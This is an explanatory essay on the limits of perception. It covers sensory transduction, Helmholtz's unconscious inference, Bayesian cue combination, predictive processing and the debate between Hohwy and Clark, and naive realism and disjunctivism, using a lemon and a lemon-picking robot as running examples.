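# The limits of perception: how much of the world an agent can know through its senses

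## How senses turn the world into signals, and what is in dispute

Perception is how an agent learns about its surroundings through its senses. The agent may be an animal, a person or a machine, and its senses may be eyes and ears or cameras and microphones. Each sense responds to only a few physical quantities. Physiologists and engineers largely agree on how the senses work, but philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people see the world itself or only something it causes in them, and about whether the world is anything like the way it looks.

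When a person sees a lemon on a table, the peel absorbs part of the daylight that falls on it and scatters the rest, and some of the scattered light enters the eye. The cornea and lens bend this light to form an image on the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. There the light reaches the photoreceptors: rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which work in bright light and come in three types. *Visual Neurorestoration*, a review of ways to restore sight, describes how a photon then changes the shape of a light-sensitive molecule inside the receptor. This sets off a chain of reactions that closes channels in the cell's membrane and changes its voltage. The signals that reach the brain are therefore electrical and chemical.

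Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that one cone can transmit about 270 bits per second (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), so the six million cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve, which carries the eye's output to the brain, has about a million fibres. Under strong stimulation each fibre fires some 50 pulses a second, at about 2 bits per pulse, so the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. The retina must therefore compress the signal at least tenfold. This compression need not lose information, since neighbouring cones often respond to nearly the same light. Behaviour has a far lower rate. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and English text carries about one bit per character, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in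 memory contests and computer games, and they call the gap between sensory input and behavioural output unexplained. The gap implies that the senses do not deliver too little information per second, so if they keep something from us, the reason is which facts they transmit.

Somewhere along this chain, the person comes to see a yellow, oval thing within reach. What a perceiver experiences or registers at a given moment is called a percept. Some philosophers use the word for an inner mental object that stands between the perceiver and the lemon, but the plain sense of the word doesn't assume that such an object exists. The person then reaches out, with a hand already shaped for something of a lemon's size, and would be surprised to find that the lemon had no back. Many researchers explain such expectations by a world-model, an internal state that represents the surroundings and that the agent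 uses to predict them and to act. Not everyone accepts that people have one. Favela and a co-author reject both inner representations and inference. They write as ecological psychologists, members of a school founded by James Gibson that studies perception as part of an animal's dealings with its environment.

A robot that picks lemons off a conveyor belt goes through the same steps with different parts. A lens projects an image onto a chip, each light-sensitive cell of the chip builds up electric charge according to the light it receives, and a converter turns the charges into numbers. Software uses the numbers to estimate where the lemon is and sends commands to the motors of the arm. The percept here is just the recorded array of numbers, and we need not suppose that the robot experiences yellow. The simplest design has no world-model either. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback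 policies* (2025) uses the term "reactive policy" for a rule that always assigns the same action to the same observation. Other machines do have models. Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026), in *The Sensation Modulating Network*, mention models that a system learns for planning, maps that a robot draws while it locates itself on them, and models of the robot's own body. They object that engineers build all of these from outside the agent, whereas an animal would build them from its own activity. The term "world-model" covers both the engineered models and the animal's.

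Transducers, such as the retina and the camera chip, turn a physical quantity into a signal. Electropedia, the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, requires in its entry *transducer* (1992) that the output be related to the input "but of different physical nature". The JCGM, a joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, lists thermocouples, strain gauges and pH electrodes as examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) pointed out in *How direct is visual perception?* that such a definition is too broad for a theory of perception. An art expert who can reliably recognize a genuine Leonardo at a glance turns paintings into judgments, so the whole person would count as a transducer for Leonardos.

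Their remedy is to separate two things that normally occur together and see which one the device responds to. People see a lemon when a hologram reproduces the light from a lemon that isn't there, and they see nothing when a real lemon is in the dark. The eye is therefore a transducer for light, not for lemons. The dispute begins over how people get from detecting light to perceiving a lemon.

### Selecting and merging

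A transducer limits what an agent can perceive in two ways. It selects, because most quantities have no effect on it. The eye doesn't respond to the magnetic field in the kitchen or to the lemon's temperature, and it responds to only a narrow band of wavelengths of light. It also merges, because different causes can have the same effect on it. A small lemon nearby and a large one further away can cast the same image on the retina, and a white plaster lemon under a yellow lamp can reflect much the same light to the eye as a real lemon in daylight.

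Roboticists have an exact way to describe this. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) treats a sensor as a function h from X, the set of states the robot can be in, to Y, the set of possible readings. The states compatible with a reading y are then

h⁻¹(y) = { x ∈ X : h(x) = y }.

Every state belongs to exactly one such set, so the sensor divides X into cells, each containing states that give the same reading. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) gives the example of a proximity sensor that returns TRUE within five centimetres of a wall and FALSE otherwise. This sensor can't distinguish being one centimetre from a kitchen wall from being four centimetres from a garage wall. A different kind of sensor divides X differently. For example, adding one that detects whether the lights are on turns the robot's two cells into four. Adding an identical proximity sensor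 in the same spot would create no new cells.

In this formalism, selecting is a kind of merging, since two states that differ only in an unmeasured quantity give the same reading. The two still need to be distinguished because they have different remedies. A thermometer accurate to a millionth of a degree merges only nearly identical temperatures, but no improvement to it will let it detect colour. An unfiltered light meter responds to the whole visible range but returns a single number, so a dim white light and a bright red one can give the same reading, and a few filters would distinguish them. The distinction also matters in arguments about perception, because the fact that the eye misses most wavelengths is no evidence that it is unreliable about the ones it detects.

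Merging can also pay. *Mitochondrial Retinopathies* puts the average at about 60 rods and 2 cones for each ganglion cell, the type of cell whose fibre runs up the optic nerve, and at as many as 200 rods towards the edge of the retina. The brain cannot tell which of those 200 caught the light. Their pooled signal, however, makes a glimmer detectable that one rod alone could not get across. At the very centre of the retina, where there are only cones, the numbers of cones and fibres almost match, and vision is sharpest. (The same source counts 3 million cones per eye, half of Zheng and Meister's figure, but the pooling does not depend on which is right.)

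### Müller's law of specific nerve energies

Anyone who closes an eye and presses gently on the eyeball sees colour where there is no light. The German physiologist Johannes Müller used cases like this to argue for a general law that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is active, not on what set it off. Isaac (2019), in *Realism without tears I*, reconstructs the law from the ten principles Müller set out in a handbook of physiology in 1840. Müller's evidence was that one cause can give different sensations in different senses, and different causes can give the same kind of sensation in one sense. An electric current produces a flash in the eye and a ringing in the ear, and a vibrating tuning fork produces a tone in the ear but a tickle on the skin. Light, pressure and electricity all make a person see something. Müller left open whether the kind of sensation is determined by the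 nerve itself or by the place in the brain where it ends, though his own evidence, which included a patient who had visions after losing an eye, pointed to the brain.

One of the two directions is more secure than the other. Nobody doubts that the same battery stimulated both the eye and the ear, but it is more open to dispute whether the battery and a chocolate cake both produce "tastes". The psychologist J. W. Bridges objected in 1912 that the odd sensations never fool anybody, because they always have a quality of their own. Isaac answers that people do mistake ringing ears for an outside hum, and that a person can compare the purple of a pressed eye with the purple of a flower, which would make no sense if the two had nothing in common. I think most readers will grant that Isaac has the stronger argument, but the dispute matters little here.

 

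A nerve signal does not identify its cause. The fact that pressing on an eye makes a person see any colour at all is enough to show this, since pressure, not light, caused the signal.

Gibson objected, on different grounds, that Müller had made a rare accident into the model of all perception, when people normally respond to patterns of input that do specify their causes. Müller would have granted much of this. He knew that the eye's structure suits it to light and the ear's to vibrations in the air, so the usual cause of a sensation is nearly always the actual one. But he also drew the stronger conclusion that sensation conveys to consciousness a condition of the nerve, not a quality of an outside body. He wrote that a hand on a table feels only the patch of skin that the table touches. That is a claim about what a person is aware of, and it goes beyond the experiments, which establish only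 what causes a sensation.

### Four meanings of "direct"

Someone can accept all of the physiology and still reply to Müller that the hand obviously feels the table, and feels it directly, because "direct" has at least four meanings in this debate.

Nobody defends the view that sight is direct in the sense that no causal steps separate the object from the perceiver. Light takes time to travel, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* gives the extreme case of a star that has ceased to exist by the time its light arrives. Some have argued that the stargazer must therefore be seeing an item in the mind that exists now. The article reasonably rejects this inference, which assumes that a person can see only what exists at the moment of seeing. The fact that seeing is a causal process that takes time gives no reason to assume that.

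"Direct" can also mean "without inference", and Fodor and Pylyshyn use it only in this sense. They think that most perception is inferential but insist that some must be direct, because inference needs premises and the first premises cannot come from inference. Genone, in *Recent Work on Naïve Realism*, finds this a poor definition of direct perception, because what a person senses is a separate question from which beliefs the person forms and how. Reading a newspaper and seeing flames can both make someone aware that a fire broke out, but only seeing the flames is sensory awareness of the fire.

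Genone prefers a third meaning, on which a person perceives a thing directly if and only if they don't have to perceive anything else in order to perceive it. Someone watching live television sees the players indirectly, by seeing a picture on a screen. The optic nerve is a step in the causal chain when a person sees a lemon, but it is not an inner object of awareness, because nobody sees a lemon by seeing the nerve. People do see a lemon by seeing its near side, and the philosopher Frank Jackson once concluded that they never directly see whole objects. Genone avoids this conclusion by not counting an object's parts as further objects of perception.

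Direct realists hold that people perceive ordinary objects directly, but they accept that illusions occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) separates three cases. An experience is veridical, or accurate, if the object is as it appears. It is an illusion if a real object appears other than it is, like the plaster lemon that looks yellow under the lamp, and a hallucination if there is no such object to perceive. Direct realists claim only that a person who perceives the lemon does so without an inner intermediary.

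A theorist can accept one of these meanings and deny another. A brain might infer that a lemon is there while the person sees the lemon and no inner picture of it, since the inference would be part of the process of seeing and not something the person sees. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these meanings. In "Perception passes through the nerves, so we perceive only nerve signals," the premise is about causal steps, but the conclusion is that we perceive an inner object. "I see the lemon itself, so my brain infers nothing" treats the absence of an inner object as if it showed the absence of inference. Either conclusion might be true, but each needs a further argument.

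Four views dominate the debate. On the inference view, the perceiver unconsciously infers the likely causes of sensory signals and so builds a model of the world. Direct realists hold that people perceive the things around them, not inner stand-ins, and naive realists add that in genuine perception the object itself is part of the experience. According to cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman's interface theory, evolution shaped percepts to guide action, not to resemble reality. On the structure view, perceivers can know how things in the world relate to one another but not what those things are like in themselves; Isaac counts Müller among its adherents. All four views are compatible with the whole account of the lemon, from the peel to the hand, and some are compatible with one another.

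## The view that perception is inference to a model

A small lemon nearby can cast the same image on the retina as a large one further away, because the image fixes only the ratio of the lemon's length to its distance. Similarly, a tilted disc and an upright oval can project the same outline. Researchers call the task of working back from the image to the scene the inverse problem. Infinitely many scenes fit any one image, yet people normally see just one of them, so something besides the image must determine which one. On the inference view, the perceiver unconsciously uses knowledge about the world to select it.

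### Helmholtz's signs and Gregory's hypotheses

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave this view its classic form. He had studied under Müller and agreed that the nerve determines the kind of sensation. *The Facts of Perception* (1878) concludes that sensations are "signs, not images" of outside things. A sign, like a person's name, needn't resemble what it stands for. The same object only has to produce the same sign whenever the conditions are the same. Helmholtz thought that this was enough for discovering laws. If a kind of berry forms red pigment and sugar as it ripens, redness and sweetness will go together in our sensations of it, even if neither sensation resembles anything in the berry.

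Helmholtz explained how a perceiver gets from signs to objects by comparing perception to an argument with two premises. Past experience supplies the first, a general rule such as that light in a certain pattern comes from something round and solid within reach. The present sensation supplies the second, and the perceiver "concludes" that something round and solid is there. He called these inferences unconscious because the perceiver has forgotten the experiences behind the rule and may never have put the rule into words. Adults likewise understand their native language effortlessly, without recalling the examples they learned it from.

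The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example Helmholtz gave about touching grains of sand. Someone who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain under each thinks there are two grains. If the person then holds the fingers together with a single grain between them, the two nerves may deliver the same sensations as before, but now the person thinks there is one grain. The judgments differ because the person knows where the fingers are. Helmholtz thought that people acquire such knowledge by moving, and he described each movement that changes how things look as an experiment on how those things are arranged.

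Helmholtz's rival Ewald Hering held that the ability to see things laid out in space is inborn and gives us direct access to real objects. Helmholtz conceded that his theory did not easily explain how surely newly hatched animals move. But an inference theorist today can agree with Hering that the ability is inborn and still hold that perception is inference. A chick might inherit a rule about distance, and that rule would serve as a premise just as well as a learned one.

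The British psychologist Richard Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, described percepts as hypotheses, like those of science. They go beyond the data, because a person who sees a lemon also assumes that it has a weight and is edible, though the eyes cannot signal either property. They also predict what is about to happen, to make up for the time nerve signals take.

Gregory's most striking evidence is a hollow mask. A viewer who looks into the back of it with both eyes sees an ordinary face with its nose pointing outwards, even though the shading and the differences between the two eyes' images indicate a hollow. The face suddenly looks hollow only when the viewer is about a metre away. Gregory attributes the illusion to the visual system applying the knowledge that faces stick out. A weaker tendency to see any object as convex could also explain it, but familiarity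 with faces probably contributes, because the illusion weakens when the mask is upside down, though the mask is just as hollow.

The mask also raises a problem for the inference view. Viewers still see an ordinary face after being told that the mask is hollow, whereas a reasoner with that information ought to change the conclusion. Gregory replies that perception uses its own store of knowledge, largely separate from the person's beliefs, because it has to deliver results in a fraction of a second. He adds that if beliefs determined what people saw, they could not see anything they thought impossible. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar separation for machines. The machine would update a model of reality according to how reliable each signal is, but it would also keep the signals themselves, even when the model contradicts them. It could then represent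 two lines as equal while its visual signal still made one look longer. Gregory's reply is plausible, but an inference that ignores most of what the person knows is less like ordinary reasoning than the name suggests.

### Bayes' rule and the weighting of cues

Bayes' rule gives the inference an exact form. If s is a possible scene and y is the signal, then

P(s | y) = P(y | s) × P(s) / P(y).

P(s) is the prior, the probability of the scene before the signal arrives. P(y | s) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this signal if the scene is s. P(y) is the same for every scene, so it cancels when we compare two scenes.

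An example with invented numbers shows how the rule would produce Gregory's mask effect. Suppose that ordinary faces are a thousand times more common than hollow ones, and that at three metres the signals from the two eyes are a hundred times more probable if the face is hollow. The odds are then 1,000 to 100, or ten to one, in favour of an ordinary face. At half a metre the two eyes' images differ more, so the signals might be ten thousand times more probable if the face is hollow. The odds are then ten to one in favour of a hollow face, and the viewer now sees the mask as hollow.

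The rule also tells a perceiver how to combine two senses. Suppose that a mug looks 10 cm tall and feels 12 cm tall. Repeated estimates by sight would scatter with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and estimates by touch with one of 2 cm. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, and no height is more probable than another beforehand, the best estimate is a weighted average. Each sense gets a weight in proportion to its reliability, which is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The variances are 1 and 4, so the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25:

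weight of sight = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

weight of touch = 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2

best estimate = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm

standard deviation = √(1 / (1 + 0.25)) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89 cm

The combined estimate is more reliable than sight alone, even though touch is less reliable than sight here. Ernst (2006) points out a second advantage, that one sense can substitute for the other when it fails. Prior knowledge is combined with the sensory estimates as if it came from another sense. If the perceiver knows that mugs are usually about 9 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the best estimate falls to about 10.2 cm.

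### Ernst and Banks's experiment

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four observers who did not know the experiment's purpose judged the height of a horizontal ridge that averaged 55 mm. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror and felt it with a thumb and finger hidden below the mirror, where two motorized devices pushed back as a solid ridge would. The experimenters could therefore give the ridge different heights for sight and touch. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

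They first measured each sense alone. Observers compared two ridges, one after the other, for a second each, and said which was taller. The threshold was the difference in height at which observers chose correctly 84 percent of the time. It was about 8.5 percent of the ridge's height by touch, and by sight it rose from 4 percent with a clean picture to 20 percent with the noisiest. Because a threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of a sense's estimates, these figures can be used to predict the weight of sight with no adjustable parameters. It should be about 0.8 with the clean picture and about 0.15 with the noisiest.

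The observers then used both senses at once on ridges whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. If a ridge with a seen height of 58 mm and a felt height of 52 mm seemed as tall as an ordinary 57 mm ridge, sight had a weight of (57 − 52) / (58 − 52), or about 0.83. The weights Ernst and Banks measured, and the thresholds for the two senses together, were close to the predictions at every noise level. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have adjusted the weights within the second that each ridge was presented. None of them noticed that the seen and felt heights ever differed.

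The result also explains an older finding. When people hold a square while looking at it through a lens that makes it appear rectangular, the shape they perceive is almost entirely the one they see. Psychologists had named this "visual capture". On Ernst and Banks's account, sight dominates touch only when it is much more reliable. When the picture was noisiest, their observers relied mostly on touch.

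The experiment tested only four people on one property, although Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the test to shape. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11 percent, and Ernst and Banks suspected that observers might disregard one of the senses if the conflict were larger. More importantly, their calculation treats all heights as equally probable beforehand, so the experiment supports the weighting of cues but doesn't test the use of stored knowledge, which Helmholtz and Gregory cared about most.

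It also does not show that the brain calculates any weights. Ernst and Banks describe a simpler mechanism, in which some neurons respond to seen height and others to felt height, each most strongly to its own preferred value. A clear picture gives the visual responses a sharp peak, and a noisy one spreads them out. If other neurons multiply the two patterns of response, the peak of the product lies nearer to the sharper of the two peaks. The weighting would then happen without any neuron representing a variance.

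### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a family of theories about how the brain might apply stored knowledge to its sensory signals. Its best-known proponents include the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth and the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark. In the traditional account, the visual system assembles a percept from the bottom up, from points of light to edges, then shapes, and finally a whole object such as a lemon. Clark (2015) explains in *Radical predictive processing* how the new theories reverse this order. In these theories, the brain starts with a guess about what is there and uses it to predict the signals.

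The guess comes from a generative model of the world, which predicts the signals that a given state of the world would produce. The model has many levels. If the highest level represents a lemon, it predicts a curved yellow surface at the level below, and that level predicts edges and patches of colour further down. Each level compares the prediction it receives with its own activity and sends upwards only what the prediction fails to account for, which is called the prediction error.

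The brain then weights each error by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance and the same quantity as reliability in the mug example. Errors from the eyes count for a lot in good light but little in thick fog, so in fog the prior guess persists. Hohwy and Friston explain attention as an increase in the weight of some errors relative to others.

Next, the brain revises the guess to reduce the weighted error. Suppose sight has already given an estimate of 10 cm for the mug, so the brain predicts the hand will also feel 10 cm. Touch instead gives 12 cm, an error of 2 cm. With a weight of 0.2, the error moves the estimate up by 0.4 cm, to 10.4 cm. This matches the earlier answer because correcting a prediction by its weighted error is one way to carry out Bayes' rule.

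The brain can also reduce an error by changing the sensory signals. In this theory, a person who reaches for a lemon first predicts how the arm will feel as it moves. The arm is still at rest, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes in the spinal cord remove the error by moving the arm. People also look around for signals that would confirm or refute a guess, much as Helmholtz's perceiver experiments by moving. Friston calls the use of action to make predictions come true "active inference".

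Clark illustrates the role of context with an ambiguous character that people read as the number 13 when it follows 12 and as the letter B when it follows A, because the context changes what they expect. The same errors that correct a guess can also, more slowly, train the model that produced it. Clark describes a computer network that Rao and Ballard built in 1999 and trained on thousands of patches from photographs of natural scenes. Each level was trained only to predict the activity of the level below, and the network had no built-in information that scenes contain edges. After training, its first level responded to edges and bars, and its second to larger patterns that combined them.

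### How far the evidence reaches

The network shows that prediction can teach a system something about the structure of its input, but not that brains learn this way. For the brain, proponents cite imaging studies, experiments on perception and mathematical models. Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, draws a much larger conclusion from such evidence, that reducing prediction error is the only principle of the brain's activity. But he mostly assumes this principle in the paper and argues for what would follow from it. Part of the principle's appeal is that it would unify so much. Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty*, recalls that for many years he thought the brain was probably a rag-bag of separate tricks. Ernst and Banks's data don't rule that out, since weighting cues by reliability might be one of the tricks.

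Proponents also disagree about how literally to take the word "inference". In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that the brain looks "as if" it uses a generative model to make sense of its inputs. He means that the mathematics of the brain's activity can be read as the mathematics of inference, and he thinks this equivalence allows several interpretations. This claim is weaker than Helmholtz's. Ecological psychologists, who reject inner models, could accept the equations and still deny that the brain infers anything.

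A theory that explains perception, attention and action with one quantity may also be hard to refute. If a prediction fails, a defender can often say that the brain gave the error a low weight. One remedy is for rival theorists to agree beforehand on what would count against each theory. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) describes such a plan. Its co-authors include Friston, as well as Giulio Tononi and Cyriel Pennartz, who developed the two theories that the project tests against active inference. The plan distinguishes predictions that follow from a theory's core from those that depend on auxiliary assumptions, and it proposes a numerical measure of how far the combined data support each theory. The paper reports no results. All three are theories of consciousness, so a success for active inference would be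 only indirect evidence that seeing a lemon is a kind of inference.

There is also a limit to what the inverse problem can prove. In *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, Clark uses the example of gannets, seabirds that dive into the water for fish. A gannet has to know when it will hit the surface. If a patch of water has width S and lies at distance d, its image has an angular size θ of about S/d. If the bird approaches at speed v, the image grows at a rate θ′ of about Sv/d². Dividing one by the other gives

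θ / θ′ = d / v,

which is the time left before impact if the speed stays constant. (A diving bird speeds up, so the result is only approximate.) The image doesn't reveal the width, the distance or the speed, but its rate of expansion is enough to time the dive. Gibson's followers have long stressed cases of this kind. The inverse problem shows that perceivers need prior knowledge only for the facts that their signals leave open, and an agent that moves may need fewer of those facts than a single still image suggests.

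Clark takes this as a reason to reform predictive processing, not to abandon it. He opposes what he calls the conservative version, in which the brain builds an inner mirror of the world and then consults it. In his radical version, the brain often predicts just enough to guide the next action and uses a richer model only when the task requires one.

### Sense-data and the inner viewer

An older theory also holds that we infer objects, but it adds a special kind of thing from which we infer them. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that the mind is immediately aware only of its own ideas. Bertrand Russell gave the theory its best-known modern form in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). As Russell walks around a table, its apparent colour and shape change but the table itself does not, so he concluded that what he immediately sees cannot be the table. He called the things we are immediately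 aware of sense-data, and held that we know the table only by inference from them. Other philosophers have argued for sense-data from hallucination, in which something yellow seems to be present but there is no lemon.

A familiar objection is that an inner picture needs an inner viewer. If a person can see a lemon only by way of a picture in the mind, then something in the mind must see that picture, perhaps by way of another picture, and so on without end. Sense-data theorists can stop the regress at the first step by holding that the mind is immediately aware of sense-data, so only outer objects need an intermediary. But they must then explain why the mind can't be immediately aware of the lemon itself.

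Hohwy has a better answer, which removes the inner viewer. In his account, the hypothesis that best predicts the signals determines what the person experiences, and nothing inside the person looks at it. Likewise, the lemon-picking robot has no component that inspects a picture of a lemon. Inference therefore doesn't require sense-data, and the objection to an inner viewer doesn't apply to predictive processing.

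Seth has popularized the description of perception as "controlled hallucination", because the brain generates the content of experience in both hallucination and perception, but in perception signals from the world keep it in check. The phrase emphasizes how much the brain contributes, but it also suggests that we experience only something private and not the world itself, which the inference view doesn't imply. Because of the control, a change in a lemon that someone is looking at ordinarily produces a change in their percept.

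### Is the brain shut in?

Hohwy still thinks that predictive processing cuts the mind off from the world in an important sense. He borrows an example from the philosophy of science, in which you find a footprint in the snow outside your window and conclude that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, which is in turn your evidence for the burglar. This circle is harmless until someone suggests that hoaxers made the print. You can't reply that there was a burglar, since the footprint was your reason for thinking so. You need independent evidence, such as a broken lock.

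The brain's total sensory input is like the footprint, except that no independent evidence exists, because any further evidence would also have to arrive through the senses. Hohwy concludes that there is an "evidentiary boundary" at the senses. The brain can only infer what lies beyond this boundary and can never rule out that a deceiving scientist produces all of its signals.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Suppose that the deceiver's signals match those of the real world perfectly, so that both hypotheses give every signal y the same probability. The likelihoods then cancel, and

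P(world | y) / P(deceiver | y) = P(world) / P(deceiver).

No amount of evidence changes a perceiver's odds against the deceiver. The perceiver may begin with odds of a billion to one, but experience can't show that those were the right starting odds. Helmholtz conceded something similar in 1878, when he wrote that he did not see how anyone could refute the view that life is a dream, though he thought it very improbable.

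Clark accepts that the brain works by prediction and error correction, but he denies that this shuts the mind off from the world. In a passage that Hohwy quotes, he writes that we perceive "not some internal representation or hypothesis but (precisely) the world". In his view, these processes are how the brain keeps track of the world, so they are no more a barrier than the lens of the eye is. In *Busting out*, he adds that a predictive brain can be just one part of the mind, within a larger circuit that includes the body and the things a person uses, and that action helps constitute our knowing contact with the world.

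Hohwy replies that adding speed, levels or action to the process does not change its basic character. A record of rainfall and its average carry information about the rain, but they are not the rain itself. A sophisticated brain is on the same side of the boundary as a crude device with a barely informative model. Hohwy has since extended the idea in *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), which interprets an agent's existence in terms of gathering evidence for its own model.

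Hohwy is right that our evidence can't rule out the deceiver. Neither Clark's reply nor any other theory of how the brain works changes this, since the odds above don't depend on how the brain calculates them. But it doesn't follow that we fail to perceive the world. You may be unable to prove that the woman across the street is your sister and not a perfect double, but if she is, you are seeing your sister. Whether you also know that it is her depends on whether knowledge requires evidence against every rival hypothesis, which predictive processing doesn't settle. Hohwy's comparison with rainfall also assumes part of what he wants to show. Someone who reads a rain gauge looks at a record instead of the rain, but on Hohwy's own account nobody looks at the brain's model.

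## The view that we perceive the world itself

Hohwy holds that nobody looks at the model in the brain, and direct realists draw the everyday conclusion that a person looking at a lemon sees the lemon itself. Naive realists defend this as a claim about what an experience consists of, while James Gibson and other ecological psychologists defend it as a claim about how much the light at the eye reveals. The two claims are independent, since Gibson could be wrong about the light even if naive realists are right about experience.

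### Experiences that contain their objects

*Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science* (French and Phillips, 2023) explains naive realism by comparing an experience to a car crash. When a car hits a wall, the car and the wall are constituents of the crash, which could not have happened without them. Naive realists think that seeing a lemon is also an event, and that the lemon is a constituent of it. They think the lemon's colour and shape partly make up what the experience is like, and that the experience could not have occurred without a lemon.

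Many philosophers who reject sense-data prefer intentionalism, the theory that the experience represents the lemon as being a certain way. Intentionalists can be direct realists too, because they don't think anyone sees the representation. In their view, a person sees the lemon if it causes the representation in the right way, but the same experience could occur with no lemon there, much as a sentence can be written down whether or not it is true. Direct realists therefore disagree about whether the lemon is part of the experience.

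The main argument for naive realism is that it fits how experience seems. People who try to describe what seeing a lemon is like end up describing the lemon. M. G. F. Martin, a leading naive realist, adds an argument from imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) sets it out. Martin claims that to visualize an apple is to imagine seeing one. If seeing were only a kind of representing, we could imagine seeing an apple and leave open whether the imagined scene contained one. But when we visualize an apple, the imagined scene does seem to contain one. Critics reply that people can visualize an apple without imagining any experience of it, and that introspection may be a poor guide to what experiences are.

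Martin answers the doubt about introspection by arguing that everyone has to admit some error. Naive realists must say that hallucinations are not what they seem, but their opponents must say this about every experience. This gives naive realism a modest advantage. It is modest because once introspection is wrong about hallucinations, it isn't much more surprising that it should be wrong about other experiences.

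### The argument from illusion

David Hume thought that "the slightest philosophy" was enough to destroy naive realism. He argued much as Russell later did, from a table that seems to shrink as we walk away from it. It isn't obvious, however, that the table does seem to shrink. It fills less of the view, but it still looks like a table of the same size. The plaster lemon under a yellow lamp is a better example, and twentieth-century philosophers would have argued from it as follows:

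1. The plaster lemon looks yellow, but it is white.
2. Whenever something looks yellow to a person, the person is aware of something that really is yellow.
3. So the person is aware of something other than the plaster lemon.
4. Seeing a real lemon in daylight is the same sort of experience, so there too the person is aware of something other than the lemon.

Naive realists and intentionalists both reject the principle that something must be yellow whenever something looks yellow. C. D. Broad had defended such a principle by asking why a tilted penny should look elliptical, and not some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an answer from the naive realist Bill Brewer. A white piece of chalk can look red in abnormal light because, in that light, it resembles red chalk in the respects that matter to vision. The plaster lemon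 looks yellow for the same kind of reason, which involves the object, the lamp and the visual system but no yellow thing in the mind. The argument also has a logical gap, because a person aware of some yellow thing might be aware of the plaster lemon as well.

A subtler objection is that a red car looks red in daylight but orange under a street lamp. If the experience is made up of the car and its colour, which are the same both times, the car should look the same. French and Phillips reply that what an experience is like also depends on how the person is in contact with the object, which includes the lighting. They give the same answer to critics who point out that genetic differences make some people with normal colour vision slightly more sensitive to red light than others, so one object may look different to two healthy observers.

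This reply is consistent, but it reduces the object's role in explaining the experience as it gives more of that role to the way of seeing. French and Phillips claim to explain only illusions that arise from conditions such as lighting and perspective, and they doubt that all illusions have the same explanation. Gregory's hollow mask seems harder to explain because the illusion occurs in ordinary light.

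### The argument from hallucination

In an illusion there is at least an object to see. The hallucinations that matter here have none, and they are more perfect than those that drugs or illness usually produce. Philosophers need only the possibility of an experience that the person could not tell from seeing a lemon. A few doubt even that possibility, but most grant it, and the argument then runs:

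1. A person could have an experience that introspection could not distinguish from seeing a lemon, although no lemon was there.
2. That experience would not have a lemon as a constituent.
3. Experiences that a person cannot tell apart by introspection are of the same fundamental kind. (This is the common-kind premise.)
4. So the experience of seeing a real lemon does not have the lemon as a constituent either.

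Crane (2005), in *What is the problem of perception?*, shows that the common-kind premise is essential, because without it we can consistently hold both that real lemons shape our experience of them and that perfect hallucinations are possible. Crane finds the premise plausible because an experience, unlike a lemon, seems to be nothing more than how it appears to the person having it.

Disjunctivists reject the premise. Their name comes from the "either/or" in their view. If it looks to someone as if there is a lemon, the person is either seeing a lemon or hallucinating one, and these are fundamentally different events. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the example of a bar of soap, which can look just like a lemon without being a fruit. Disjunctivists can allow that seeing and hallucinating share a feature, which is that a person cannot tell either of them from seeing by introspection. They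 deny only that this feature is the basic nature of both.

An opponent may object that an experience, unlike soap, has no hidden nature. French and Phillips answer that the inability to tell two things apart may hold in only one direction. A drunk man may be unable to tell that he isn't sober, while a sober man can tell that he isn't drunk. Perhaps a hallucinator cannot tell that she isn't seeing a lemon, although someone who sees a lemon is in a position to know that she isn't hallucinating.

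J. M. Hinton first worked out the position in the 1960s and 1970s, by asking what people mean when they say "I seem to see a flash of light." Philosophers had taken such remarks to report an inner event common to seeing and hallucinating. Hinton proposed that they mean only "Either I see a flash of light, or I am having the illusion of one," which leaves open which of the two has happened. Paul Snowdon, himself a disjunctivist, objected that a statement can have an "either/or" form even when its two halves have a common element. For example, "She wrote down either 2 or an odd prime" is equivalent to "She wrote down a prime," and all primes share a nature. Hinton therefore showed that ordinary talk doesn't commit us to a common element in seeing and hallucinating, but he didn't show that there is none.

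John McDowell's reasons concern knowledge. He holds that a person who sees a lemon has better evidence for it than a hallucinator has, even though a hallucination can seem just like seeing. On his account, an appearance can be either a mere appearance or a fact made evident to someone, and the person who sees the lemon has the fact itself as evidence. This conflicts with Hohwy's argument for a boundary at the senses, in which he treats as evidence only the signals that the deceiver's victim would also receive.

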